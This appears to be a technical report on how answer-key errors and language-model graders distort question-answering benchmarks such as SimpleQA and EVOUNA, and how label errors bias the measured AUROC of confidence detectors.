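OpenAI checked SimpleQA's answer key by having a third person answer a random sample of 1,000 questions. The answers matched the key 94.4% of the time. OpenAI's researchers inspected the other 5.6% and found that half of these cases (2.8% of the sample) were mistakes by the third person or correct answers that the automated grader had rejected. The other half were real problems, such as ambiguous questions or websites that gave conflicting answers. OpenAI therefore estimated that about 3% of the dataset is faulty.

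Given sampling error alone, the true share could be between about 2% and 4%. The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because the researchers inspected only disagreements. If all three people relied on the same mistaken web page, the researchers would have missed the error.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is Google's revision of SimpleQA, cut from 4,326 questions to 1,000. The table reports SimpleQA's F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It is unrelated to token F1.

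| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Remove questions with shared sources, near-duplicates, and questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and answer types | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove or repair non-numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Remove numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
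| Add acceptable ranges to numeric keys | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Most cuts had nothing to do with wrong keys. The two steps that dealt with conflicting sources removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, far above OpenAI's 3%. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers selected questions. In the earlier steps, they favoured questions on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were all marked incorrect. A wrong key makes every well-informed model look incorrect, so this selection probably raised the share of questions with wrong keys.

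But it cannot explain the whole gap. At OpenAI's rate of 2.8%, the original dataset would have contained about 121 faulty questions, fewer than the 145 that Haas and colleagues removed from less than a third of the dataset. Either OpenAI's estimate was too low or the second audit used a stricter standard.

The repairs also changed what counts as correct. The original grading prompt required numbers to match the key to its last significant figure. Haas and colleagues instead wrote an acceptable range into the key, usually about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones. Small counts still need an exact match. For the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, the key is 8,282 with a range of 8,199 to 8,365, so 8,333 now passes. On the same 1,073 questions, the new ranges raised Gemini's score by 1.9 points. They prevent strict errors where sources differ slightly, but they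 can also cause lenient ones. For example, the key to a question about the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 allows any answer from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157.

The researchers also corrected dates that were too precise or not precise enough for the question, and rewrote other parts of the grading prompt. To find the prompt's weak points, they graded each response ten times with high randomness and read the responses whose grades disagreed most. The new prompt tells the grader to judge only the direct answer and to ignore extra information that does not contradict the key. If a response lists several candidates without choosing one, it counts as "not attempted", so a model gets no credit for listing guesses. The prompt also includes more examples of evasive replies to help the grader recognise abstentions. It grew from 963 to 1,124 words.

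Epoch AI still uses Google's grading prompt, but in August 2026 it began telling models to guess when unsure. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions they declined to answer fell from 15% to under 1%. A faulty key can cause a grading error only when a model attempts an answer, so faulty keys can now affect more grades.

### EVOUNA checked against the facts

When Wang and colleagues built EVOUNA, they removed answer keys with severe defects, such as a single bracket as the answer to a question about *Gossip Girl*. They deliberately kept keys with factual errors and graded against them, so the labels reflect those errors. This helps explain why Feng and colleagues, when they checked the facts, found that about 30% of the "incorrect" labels and 4% of the "correct" ones were wrong.

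Feng and colleagues drew 998 answers, roughly half of them marked incorrect in EVOUNA, and had people fact-check 400. These were all 167 answers on which the researchers' own grader disagreed with at least one of three graders that use only the answer key, plus a random sample of 233 from the rest. The researchers then weighted the results to correct for oversampling the disputed answers.

Annotator agreement was 0.85 on the random sample but only 0.50 on the disputed answers, so the 30% depends partly on difficult judgments. The adjudicator probably did not inflate it, though. Of the 44 answers on which the first two annotators disagreed, the adjudicator marked 31 incorrect and only 7 correct. A smaller concern is that a few facts may have changed between April 2023, when the systems produced most of their answers, and the fact-checking in 2026.

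The 30% and 4% are shares of EVOUNA's labels, and should not be read as the error rates *s* and *l*. Overall, EVOUNA marks about 78% of its answers correct. If the shares in the sample hold for the full collection, then for every 100 answers:

| | Marked correct | Marked incorrect | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factually correct** | 74.3 | 6.7 | *s* = 6.7 / 81.0 = 8% |
| **Factually incorrect** | 3.5 | 15.5 | *l* = 3.5 / 19.0 = 18% |

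There are about twice as many strict errors as lenient ones, but the lenient error rate is higher because it is calculated over the incorrect answers, which are few. Overall, about one label in ten is wrong.

### Grades between correct and incorrect

Some disagreements about labels arise because one binary label has to cover several relations between an answer and its key. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) defines eight classes. The table applies them to one of the paper's examples, a request to name three cities in Europe. The key, "Paris, Rome and Madrid", and the answers are invented.

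| Class | Answer | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris, Rome and Madrid | accepts |
| Equivalent | Madrid, Rome and Paris | rejects: strict error |
| Alternative-correct | Oslo, Vienna and Prague | rejects: strict error |
| Overinclusive, valid | Paris, Rome and Madrid, all of them capitals | accepts |
| Partial | Paris and Rome | rejects |
| Overinclusive, invalid | Paris, Rome and Madrid, and also Cairo | accepts: lenient error |
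| Invalid | Cairo, Lima and Tokyo | rejects |
| Contradictory | Europe has no cities | rejects |

The classes run roughly from best to worst, with the first three about equal. "Alternative-correct" covers true answers that are missing from the key, and the two overinclusive classes distinguish harmless elaboration from added falsehoods. "Contradictory" covers answers that conflict with the key or with the premise of the question. Yotkova and colleagues labelled 8,827 examples with the help of a language model. Human annotators relabelled 1,638 of them, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78.

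Their automatic score, CAP, turns the key and the answer into full statements. A classifier then estimates the probability that one statement entails the other (that is, guarantees its truth), contradicts it, or does neither, which counts as neutral. For each direction,

D = P(entails) + 0.3 × P(neutral),

and the final score is 0.85 × D(key → answer) + 0.15 × D(answer → key). For pairs of answers from classes of different rank, CAP gave the better answer the higher score 78% of the time, compared with 55% for ROUGE-L. It was less successful at telling valid additions from invalid ones (69%), probably because the key contains no evidence about the added claims.

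Alternative-correct answers cause a similar problem. Neither the key nor the answer "Oslo, Vienna and Prague" entails the other. The answer is as good as an exact match, but it would score only 0.3 even if the classifier were certain that both directions are neutral. The scheme has a name for this kind of answer, but a grader still needs facts from outside the key to recognise it.

Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, use entailment to judge answers that are more or less specific than the key. An answer that entails the key is at least as specific ("Oak Island, off the coast of Nova Scotia"), and an answer that the key entails is more general ("Nova Scotia"). Accepting both raised measured accuracy by 10.1% on Natural Questions and 6.5% on TriviaQA. This rule alone is too generous because the key also entails "somewhere on Earth",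 so Yao and Barbosa give more general answers partial marks based on the number of reasoning steps from the key to the answer. These marks predicted human verdicts with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for token F1.

AUROC and calibration measures usually need binary labels, so researchers have to count every grade as either correct or incorrect. *Return or Revise?*, for example, uses a grader that can return "ambiguous" but scores that verdict as incorrect. This may well create strict errors. When Feng and colleagues tested four earlier graders that could reply "cannot judge", 79% to 89% of the answers given that verdict were correct.

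## Language models as graders

A language model can recognise a correct answer even when no alias list contains its wording, so it rejects fewer correct answers than string-matching rules do. However, its grades can depend on the tone of the answer, the wording of the prompt and the facts it learned in training.

### What a grader receives and returns

A typical grading prompt contains instructions, the question, the key and the answer. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used a single sentence that asked whether the answer was correct "according to the question and golden answers", to which the grader replied yes or no. The SimpleQA prompt by Wei and colleagues is much longer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, call it the de facto standard for grading short answers. In paraphrase, it tells the grader to:

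- mark the answer correct if it contains everything important in the key and nothing that contradicts it, whatever the wording or order;
- mark it incorrect if any statement in it contradicts the key, even a tentative one;
- mark it not attempted if it leaves out something important but contradicts nothing;
- overlook misspelled names, and details that the question already implies;
- reply with a single letter for the grade.

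Other prompts supply different information. The prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) adds the alias list and an instruction to count each alias as a full answer. In one of their prompts, Sekharan and colleagues gave the grader the passage and the question instead of the key. With that prompt, the grader accepted over 90% of Claude's and Gemini's answers to questions that SQuAD 2.0 lists as unanswerable, although all of those answers are wrong according to the key.

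### How well graders agree with people

Wei and colleagues read 300 of their grader's verdicts, 100 of each kind, and disagreed with only two. The same grader looked worse in OpenAI's check of the answer key, where 15 of its 56 rejections were mistakes. The two results are compatible because about 96% of the answers in OpenAI's check matched the key, so wrongly rejecting 1.6% of those was enough to make more than a quarter of the rejections mistaken. The models that Wei and colleagues tested got fewer than half the questions right, so most of their rejected answers really were wrong.

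*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven language models and two string rules as graders of TriviaQA answers. The answers came from nine models, each given the same 400 questions. Human annotators agreed with their own majority verdict 98.5% of the time, or 96 on a chance-corrected scale where 100 is perfect. The best grader, Llama-3 70B, scored 8 points lower on that scale. Llama-3 8B scored only 59, although it agreed with the annotators on more than 80% of the answers. Even the graders closest to human judgment gave accuracy figures up to 5 points away from the human ones, and they rejected correct answers more often than they accepted wrong ones. Some graders rejected answers identical to those in the answer key.

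A poor grader can still rank models well if it makes similar errors on all of them. Containment scored only 64 on the chance-corrected scale, but its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking.

Early graders were particularly weak on long answers. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to grade answers to Natural Questions, it agreed with the human labels on 93.6% of the short answers from a trained question-answering system but on only 69.5% of Bing Chat's long ones. Containment agreed with the human labels on 82.3% of Bing Chat's answers.

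Strict errors also dominate in a more recent test on legal questions. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model graded GPT-4o's answers, and two people checked the verdicts against the official answers and the relevant legal documents:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People accept** | 61.2% | 10.8% | strict: 15% |
| **People reject** | 0.9% | 27.1% | lenient: 3% |

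The grader tended to reject answers that were true but less specific than the key.

### Inherited gaps in the key

Feng and colleagues found the same imbalance while developing their own grader. A language model given only the answer key made 66 strict errors and 5 lenient ones on a set of 624 answers. Most of the strict errors occurred where the key was incomplete.

A further test used 26 answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect but that the study's annotators judged factually correct. Graders given only the answer key gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Graders also given retrieved facts gave them average scores between 0.65 and 0.78.

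### When the key contradicts the grader's knowledge

Lee and colleagues tested the opposite problem, in which a grader ignores the key. They took questions from NQ-Open, PopQA (questions about people, places and works), SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change), and replaced each key with a wrong answer. For a random swap, they used the answer to another question, which changed the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126. For a plausible swap, they used a believable wrong answer from GPT-5, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what Iceland is made up of. They kept only swaps that contradicted the graders' own answers.

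GPT-4o then wrote one sentence to match each original key and another to match each swapped key. Thirteen language models used the SimpleQA prompt to grade both sentences against both keys. A verdict counted as correct if it followed the key the grader received.

GPT-4o's grading accuracy on SciQ fell from 98.5% with the original keys to 49.8% with random swaps, about the same as guessing. With plausible swaps, it fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5 was much steadier, falling only from 98.4% to 95.7% under random swaps on NQ-Open.

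The kinds of error differed between models. For random swaps on SciQ, the table gives the share of answers that each grader accepted.

| Grader | False answer that matches the swapped key | True answer that contradicts the swapped key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 92.7% | 76.0% |
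| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

A grader that always followed the key would have 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. One that judged only by the facts would have the reverse. GPT-4o rejected most answers of both kinds, as if an answer had to match the key and also be true.

Models trained to reason before they answer generally did better. On the same questions, Qwen-3-30B's accuracy fell by 49.3 points without reasoning and by 13.8 with it. The smaller Qwen-3-4B improved much less, with drops of 44.3 points without reasoning and 40.0 with it, because with reasoning it accepted nearly every answer. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its accuracy drop under random swaps from 48.7 points to 66.2, but slightly reduced its drop under plausible swaps. Explicitly telling it to rely only on the answer key reduced the random-swap drop to 34.1 points.

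The graders' knowledge from training probably caused the drop. When the researchers used the grader's own wrong answer as the swapped key, the drop almost disappeared, so the graders could evidently do the task. The drop was also larger when the swapped key named a famous person. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the grader had cited outside facts. In one, the key gave Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and GPT-4o rejected a matching answer, saying that the enemy is Shere Khan.

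The swaps are artificial, and random ones are far stranger than the errors in real keys. Lee and colleagues reply that a grader should apply the key whatever it contains. This is reasonable when testing whether graders follow instructions, but a truthfulness evaluation needs labels that reflect the facts, and "Bing Russell" is factually wrong. A grader that ignores a wrong key can therefore prevent a lenient error.

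Language model graders can't be relied on to correct for a wrong answer key. A well-informed model will usually give the true answer even when the key is wrong, but on SciQ, GPT-4o accepted only 14.5% of such answers when the key had been swapped for a random alternative and 6.3% when it had been swapped for a plausible one. Graders also overrode the key least often on fast-changing facts, for which keys are most likely to be out of date.

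### Hedged, multiple and partial answers

The SimpleQA prompt allows hedging as long as the answer contains the whole key and no contradiction. Hedging does affect some graders' verdicts, however. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test in which researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to 2,000 EVOUNA answers without changing the facts. The table gives the share of GPT-4's answers on which each of two graders agreed with the human verdict.

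| Grader | Correct answers, plain | Correct answers, hedged | Incorrect answers, plain | Incorrect answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |

Hedging made both graders more likely to mark answers "incorrect", especially the small one. The small grader's strict error rate rose from 5% to 52%, while its lenient error rate fell from 53% to 13%. Human judges did not show this bias. Models probably hedge more when their confidence is low, so these errors may well be dependent on confidence.

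Prompts also set different rules for incomplete answers. Under the SimpleQA prompt, if a model is asked to name Barack Obama's children and replies only "Malia", the answer is graded incorrect. If the model adds that it doesn't know the other name, the answer is graded not attempted. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of where models' uncertainty comes from, uses a separate prompt for questions with several answers, which accepts any subset of the right answers, so "Malia" could pass. Its graders agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of answers, which suggests that graders do well when the prompt specifies how to grade incomplete answers.

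If a response offers several candidate answers without choosing one, the prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* has the grader mark it "incorrect", whereas SimpleQA Verified's revised prompt has the grader mark it "not attempted".

Lists are difficult to grade even with a fixed rule. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, compared a Qwen 2.5 72B grader with human labels on 1,288 answers to reading-comprehension questions. The correlation was 0.90 for numbers but 0.35 for occupations, of which there were only 72. Many people have several occupations, and answers often named too few or too many. The grader accepted "hip hop artist" where the key was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician", and a list of five professions where the key was "actor". The annotators rejected both answers.

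Partial answers cause disagreement between strong graders too. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same grade to 98.2% of 4,160 responses. In most of the disagreements, Gemini graded the response as partial or "other" and GPT-5 graded it definitively. Even graders that agree this often can make the same mistake if they use the same incomplete answer key.

Some prompts let the grader report that it cannot judge an answer. In Feng and colleagues' tests, graders gave this verdict mostly to correct answers, so dropping those answers would remove mostly correct ones from a test. That finding rests on only 9 to 28 answers per grader, and these verdicts were also among the least likely to recur when the same grader ran again. In a later test, GPT-6.1 Terra declined to score 8% to 13% of the answers with prompts that showed only the answer key.

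For some models, abstentions by the answering model are even more common. Epoch AI found that, without an instruction to guess, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the SimpleQA Verified questions, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For a model like Haiku, how a grader distinguishes "incorrect" from "not attempted" could affect a large part of the data.

### Variation between runs, prompts and versions

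Unlike a string rule, a language model may label the same answer differently each time. One reason is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, an implementation of the two benchmarks, sets the grader's default temperature to 0.5 for SimpleQA and 1.0 for SimpleQA Verified.

At temperature 0, a model picks the most likely token at each step, which should remove most of the variation between runs. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that this held for structured physics questions but not for essays. In six runs at temperature 0, none of 60 essays received the same total every time, and some totals varied by up to 15 marks out of 100. Grading a short answer against a key is more like grading the structured questions than the essays.

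Borderline answers account for much of the instability. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a specialised model that returns the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five runs on one dataset, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, and all of these had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Luna, a general language model, was less consistent, repeating its own verdict on 71 of 82 cases.

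Repeated runs can only partly reduce this problem. Feng and colleagues split a grader's error on each answer into a systematic part, which is the same in every run, and a fluctuation around it. Averaging *R* independent runs divides the standard deviation of the fluctuation by √*R* but leaves the systematic part unchanged. A correct answer that the key omits will therefore keep its low score no matter how many times the grader runs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) also found that repeated calls made essay scores more stable but no more accurate.

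That study also found that an upgrade within one model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Grades from before and after an upgrade may therefore not be comparable, even with the same prompt.

The effect of the prompt depends on the grader. Ho and colleagues tested five variations of their grading prompt, and the correlation with human labels ranged from 0.85 to 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 72B and from 0.65 to 0.80 for the much smaller Mistral 7B. They concluded that the prompt matters little, though the difference for Mistral is hard to call small. Both models did better when the prompt left out the worked examples. Thakur and colleagues also found that graders are sensitive to the length and complexity of their instructions.

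### Preference for a grader's own family

Researchers often worry that a model will grade its own answers generously. Ho and colleagues looked for cases in which a model accepted its own answer and all six other graders rejected it. Such cases made up 5.8% of the answers that failed exact match for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.1% to 0.6% for three other models. This measure misses any false answer that at least one other grader accepted. Still, the answer key probably limits favouritism, because it gives the grader a reference to compare each answer with.

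A grader's favouritism towards its own responses is easier to find when it has no such key. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses too high after allowing for quality, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured the bias as a ratio, with 1 meaning no preference. On a test of instruction-following, GPT-5's ratio was 1.66 (95% interval 1.10 to 2.35), and Claude Sonnet's was 1.16, with an interval that included 1.

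*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models favour their own wrong responses mostly on problems they solve badly, and that longer reasoning before the verdict reduces the effect. This matters for answer matching when the key is not enough to determine whether an answer is correct, because a grader that shares the answering model's error has no basis for rejecting the answer. Sekharan and colleagues avoided direct self-grading by choosing a grader that had produced none of the answers.

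### FactForm

Feng and colleagues designed FactForm to address several of these problems after finding that grading errors could change which confidence rule looked best. FactForm adds outside facts to the answer key and replaces the grader's free-form verdict with a fixed form.

First, a language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone, so the answer being graded can't influence the evidence. A program collects about 4,000 characters of text from the results, and a second call to the model condenses that text into a short factual note. The same note is used for every answer to the question. If the text doesn't settle the question, there is no note.

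The grader then receives the question, key, note and answer, and fills in the form in a fixed order. It records whether the answer commits to one candidate, how that candidate relates to the key, and, where needed, whether the note supports it. A program converts the entries into a base score:

| Entries on the form | Base score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
| Several candidates, none chosen | 0.25 |
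| Same as the key, or more specific | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less specific than the key; the note is silent | 0.85 |
| Only part of what the question asks for; the note is silent | 0.6 |
| Different from the key; the note is silent | 0.75, 0.5 or 0, if the grader's own knowledge makes it correct, unsure or incorrect |

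A false statement about the very thing that the question asks for multiplies the base score by 0.25. The grader also estimates the probability *h* that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. If *B* is the base score after any such reduction,

final score = 0.9*B* + 0.1*h*.

The outdated key lists "Cleveland" as Ohio's largest city, but the note supports the answer "Columbus", so *B* is 1 and the final score was 1.00. A language model given only the key scored the same answer 0.

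### The test against eight graders

Feng and colleagues froze FactForm's prompt, score table and code, then compared FactForm with eight other graders on the 998 EVOUNA answers described in the previous section. The comparison uses the 384 answers that their annotators could label correct or incorrect, weighted to represent all 998. Balanced error is the average of the strict and lenient errors, so it does not depend on how many answers are correct. AUROC here is computed from the grader's scores, not a detector's. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the language model throughout.

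| Grader | Strict error | Lenient error | Balanced error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 0.416 | 0.584 |
| Token F1 | 0.666 | 0.069 | 0.368 | 0.806 |
| BEM | 0.153 | 0.395 | 0.274 | 0.854 |
| PEDANTS | 0.164 | 0.318 | 0.241 | 0.850 |
| Containment | 0.284 | 0.058 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| Language model, five-point scale | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.930 |
| Language model, score from 0 to 1 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.116 | 0.921 |
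| Language model, correct or incorrect | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.112 | 0.894 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.985 |

FactForm's balanced error was 0.035 lower than the best alternative's, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.050. The improvement came from fewer strict errors, since the correct-or-incorrect grader accepted fewer wrong answers than FactForm did. FactForm's scores also changed slightly less between two runs, by 0.014 on average, compared with 0.016 to 0.021 for the other language-model graders.

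Both the facts in the note and the form lowered FactForm's balanced error. The error rose to 0.087 without the note, and was 0.092 when the note was kept but a simple request for a probability replaced the form. Giving the three other language-model graders the note without the form cut their balanced errors by 0.017 to 0.019, about half of FactForm's advantage. The hand-picked values in the score table mattered little, since the balanced error stayed between 0.073 and 0.081 across 729 alternative tables.

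However, the test sample favours FactForm because answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect make up a much larger share of it than of the full collection. According to the published weights, EVOUNA marks about 22% of the factually correct answers in the sample as incorrect, compared with an estimated 8% in the full collection. FactForm's whole advantage comes from the answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect. On those it marks correct, the correct-or-incorrect grader had a lower balanced error than FactForm (0.192 against 0.244). A simple comparison may therefore be the better choice when the answer key is good.

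The note can also introduce errors. One system answered 9 when asked which number on the Beaufort scale equates to a gale, but the key was 8. The note loosely described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9, and FactForm scored the wrong answer at 0.98. In another case, FactForm gave a score of 0.02 to "New Zealand Cricket" as the team nicknamed the Black Caps, an answer the annotators had accepted, because it treated the answer as the governing body and not the national team.

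FactForm's lead may not carry over to other language models. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the grader, its balanced error was 0.071 on the 285 answers that all the language-model graders scored, compared with 0.050 to 0.051 for the three simpler graders. The intervals for these differences include zero, so they don't establish that FactForm was worse, but it no longer had a lead. Its scores also changed more between DeepSeek and Terra than the simpler graders' scores did, mainly because the two models filled in the form differently for about 5% of the answers.

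FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer, roughly four times as much as a grader given only the answer key. Feng and colleagues tested it only on short English answers to general-knowledge questions, with Wikipedia as the only source of evidence. When Wikipedia has little relevant information, FactForm can rely only on the key and the model's own knowledge.

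## How label errors change a detector's AUROC

AUROC compares answers in pairs, one labelled correct and one labelled incorrect, so a single wrong label affects every pair that includes that answer. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, the measured AUROC moves towards 0.5 by an amount that a short formula gives. If they are related, the measured AUROC can move in either direction, and a poor detector can score higher than a good one.

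### Four kinds of pair

A label error is independent if its probability depends only on whether the answer is truly correct. For example, a grader that rejects 3% of correct answers makes independent errors if it rejects 3% of both the high-confidence and the low-confidence ones.

Let *a* be the share of answers labelled incorrect that are truly correct, *b* the share of answers labelled correct that are truly incorrect, and *A* the true AUROC. Now pick one answer labelled correct and one labelled incorrect. Either label may be wrong, so there are four possibilities:

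| The answer labelled correct is really | The answer labelled incorrect is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | incorrect | (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*) | *A* |
| correct | correct | (1 − *b*)*a* | 1/2 |
| incorrect | incorrect | *b*(1 − *a*) | 1/2 |
| incorrect | correct | *ba* | 1 − *A* |

The middle rows pair two answers of the same true kind. Independent errors hit high and low scores alike, so either answer is equally likely to have the higher confidence. In the last row both labels are wrong, so the detector gets credit only when it has ranked the pair the wrong way round. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

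observed AUROC = (1 − *a* − *b*)*A* + (*a* + *b*)/2.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved this formula in a study of how to train classifiers on bad labels. It is easier to read after subtracting 0.5 from both sides:

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − *a* − *b*)(*A* − 0.5).

Grading errors multiply the detector's lead over chance by 1 − *a* − *b*. For EVOUNA's labels, Feng and colleagues estimated *a* at about 0.30 and *b* at about 0.04, which gives a factor of 0.66. If those errors were independent, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear to have 0.76. With exact match in their pilot, where *a* was 0.65 and *b* was 0, it would appear to have 0.64.

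Both shares follow from the strict error rate *s*, the lenient error rate *l* and the fraction π of answers that are truly correct:

*a* = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)(1 − *l*))

*b* = (1 − π)*l* / ((1 − π)*l* + π(1 − *s*)).

If half the answers are correct and the grader makes both kinds of error at the same rate *p*, then *a* and *b* both equal *p*, and the formula becomes *A*(1 − 2*p*) + *p*. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives this version in its main text but states the condition that half the answers are correct only in an appendix.

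Santilli and colleagues derive the same four-part sum, but their notation is easy to misread in a similar way. They use "TPR", which usually means sensitivity, for the share of answers marked correct that really are correct. In this report's notation, that share is 1 − *b*, while sensitivity is 1 − *s*. The two can differ widely when most answers are wrong. If 3% of correct answers and 3% of wrong answers are mislabeled, and the model is right 5% of the time, 1 − *b* is about 63% and 1 − *s* is 97%.

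### Why better models need better graders

Suppose a grader makes 3% strict errors and 3% lenient errors, all independent, and the detector's true AUROC is 0.90. The observed value depends heavily on how often the model is right:

| Model's true accuracy | *a* | *b* | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 3% | 0.88 |
| 80% | 11% | 0.8% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 22% | 0.3% | 0.81 |
| 95% | 37% | 0.2% | 0.75 |
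| 99% | 75% | 0.03% | 0.60 |

If a model answers 2,000 questions with 95% accuracy, 1,900 of its answers are correct and 100 are incorrect. The grader rejects 57 of the correct answers and 97 of the incorrect ones, so 57 of its 154 rejections, or 37%, are mistakes. Ranking those 57 correct answers highly lowers the detector's measured AUROC.

Strict errors cause nearly all of this drop in AUROC. At 95% accuracy, removing the lenient errors would leave the observed AUROC at 0.75, while removing the strict errors would raise it to 0.90. On a test where the model gets only 5% right, lenient errors cause nearly all of the drop instead.

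A grader that is accurate enough for a weak model may therefore be too inaccurate for a strong one. To keep the observed AUROC at 0.88 when the model's accuracy rises from 50% to 95%, both of the grader's error rates would have to fall from 3% to about 0.3%.

The base rate also distorts comparisons between models. With this grader, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 on a model that is right half the time would score 0.78, while one with a true AUROC of 0.90 on a model that is right 95% of the time would score 0.75. Researchers could easily conclude that detection gets harder as models improve, when the lower score is due only to worse labels.

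Averages over several datasets have the same weakness. Independent errors preserve the order of detectors within one set of labelled answers, but they can change the order of the detectors' averages across datasets. Suppose detector X has true AUROCs of 0.90 on an easy dataset (95% accuracy) and 0.70 on a harder one (50% accuracy), while detector Y has 0.80 and 0.78. X has the higher true average, 0.80 to 0.79, but with the same 3% error rate Y leads by 0.726 to 0.720. This happens because the errors shrink X's advantage on the easy dataset more than Y's advantage on the hard one.

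### A biased estimate that keeps the order

Under independent label errors, the observed AUROC of any detector better than chance is too low on average, and collecting more answers does not help. It is therefore a biased estimate, because the average of an unbiased estimate over many repetitions equals the true value. Santilli and colleagues call it "noisy but *unbiased*" in their main text but correctly describe it as "biased toward 0.5" in their appendix. Ielanskyi and colleagues also describe it as biased.

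Santilli and colleagues are right that independent errors favour no detector. When detectors are tested on the same labels, these errors multiply each detector's lead over chance by the same factor, so the expected order stays the same as long as the factor is positive. The factor is positive when *s* + *l* is less than 1, which is true for any grader better than a coin toss. If the sum were above 1, the expected order would be reversed.

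The gaps between detectors shrink by the same factor. At 95% accuracy in the example above, a true lead of 0.05 becomes 0.03. Sampling noise can then more easily reverse the ranking of two similar detectors, even though the label errors favour neither on average.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, call label noise a "quality-dependent compressor" because it lowers a perfect detector's AUROC the most and leaves a detector at 0.5 unchanged. They warn that it could erase the margins between the leading detectors, which fits strong models better than balanced data. With 10% of labels wrong on balanced data, a perfect detector scores 0.90, and the formula takes only a fifth off each margin. For a model with 95% accuracy, mislabeling 10% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones would remove more than two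 thirds of every margin.

Repeated grading can remove some independent errors if researchers combine the labels before computing the AUROC. Suppose a language model grader flips each label with a 10% chance, independently on each run, on a balanced test. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.82 on average. If researchers compute an AUROC for each run and average the results, they still get 0.82, with less variation. If they first take a majority vote over five runs for each answer, fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong and the detector scores 0.89.

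Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging AUROCs over several grading models and prompts. They report that using four graders instead of one halves the standard deviation, which reached 0.04 with a single grader. Averaging four independent draws always halves the standard deviation, so this result does not show that the average is closer to the true AUROC.

### How far a few errors can move the result

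The formula gives an expected value. Amit and colleagues also ask how much a fixed number of errors can matter. For *N* answers, half of them correct, with *e* labels wrong at random, they find an average shift of about

(*e*/*N*) × |2*A* − 1|.

This is the balanced formula again, with *p* = *e*/*N*. It matched their simulations of detectors with true AUROCs from 0.5 to 1 and label noise of 5%, 10% and 20%. In the worst case, when the errors fall on the answers that affect the AUROC most, the shift can reach 2*e*/*N*, whatever the detector's true AUROC.

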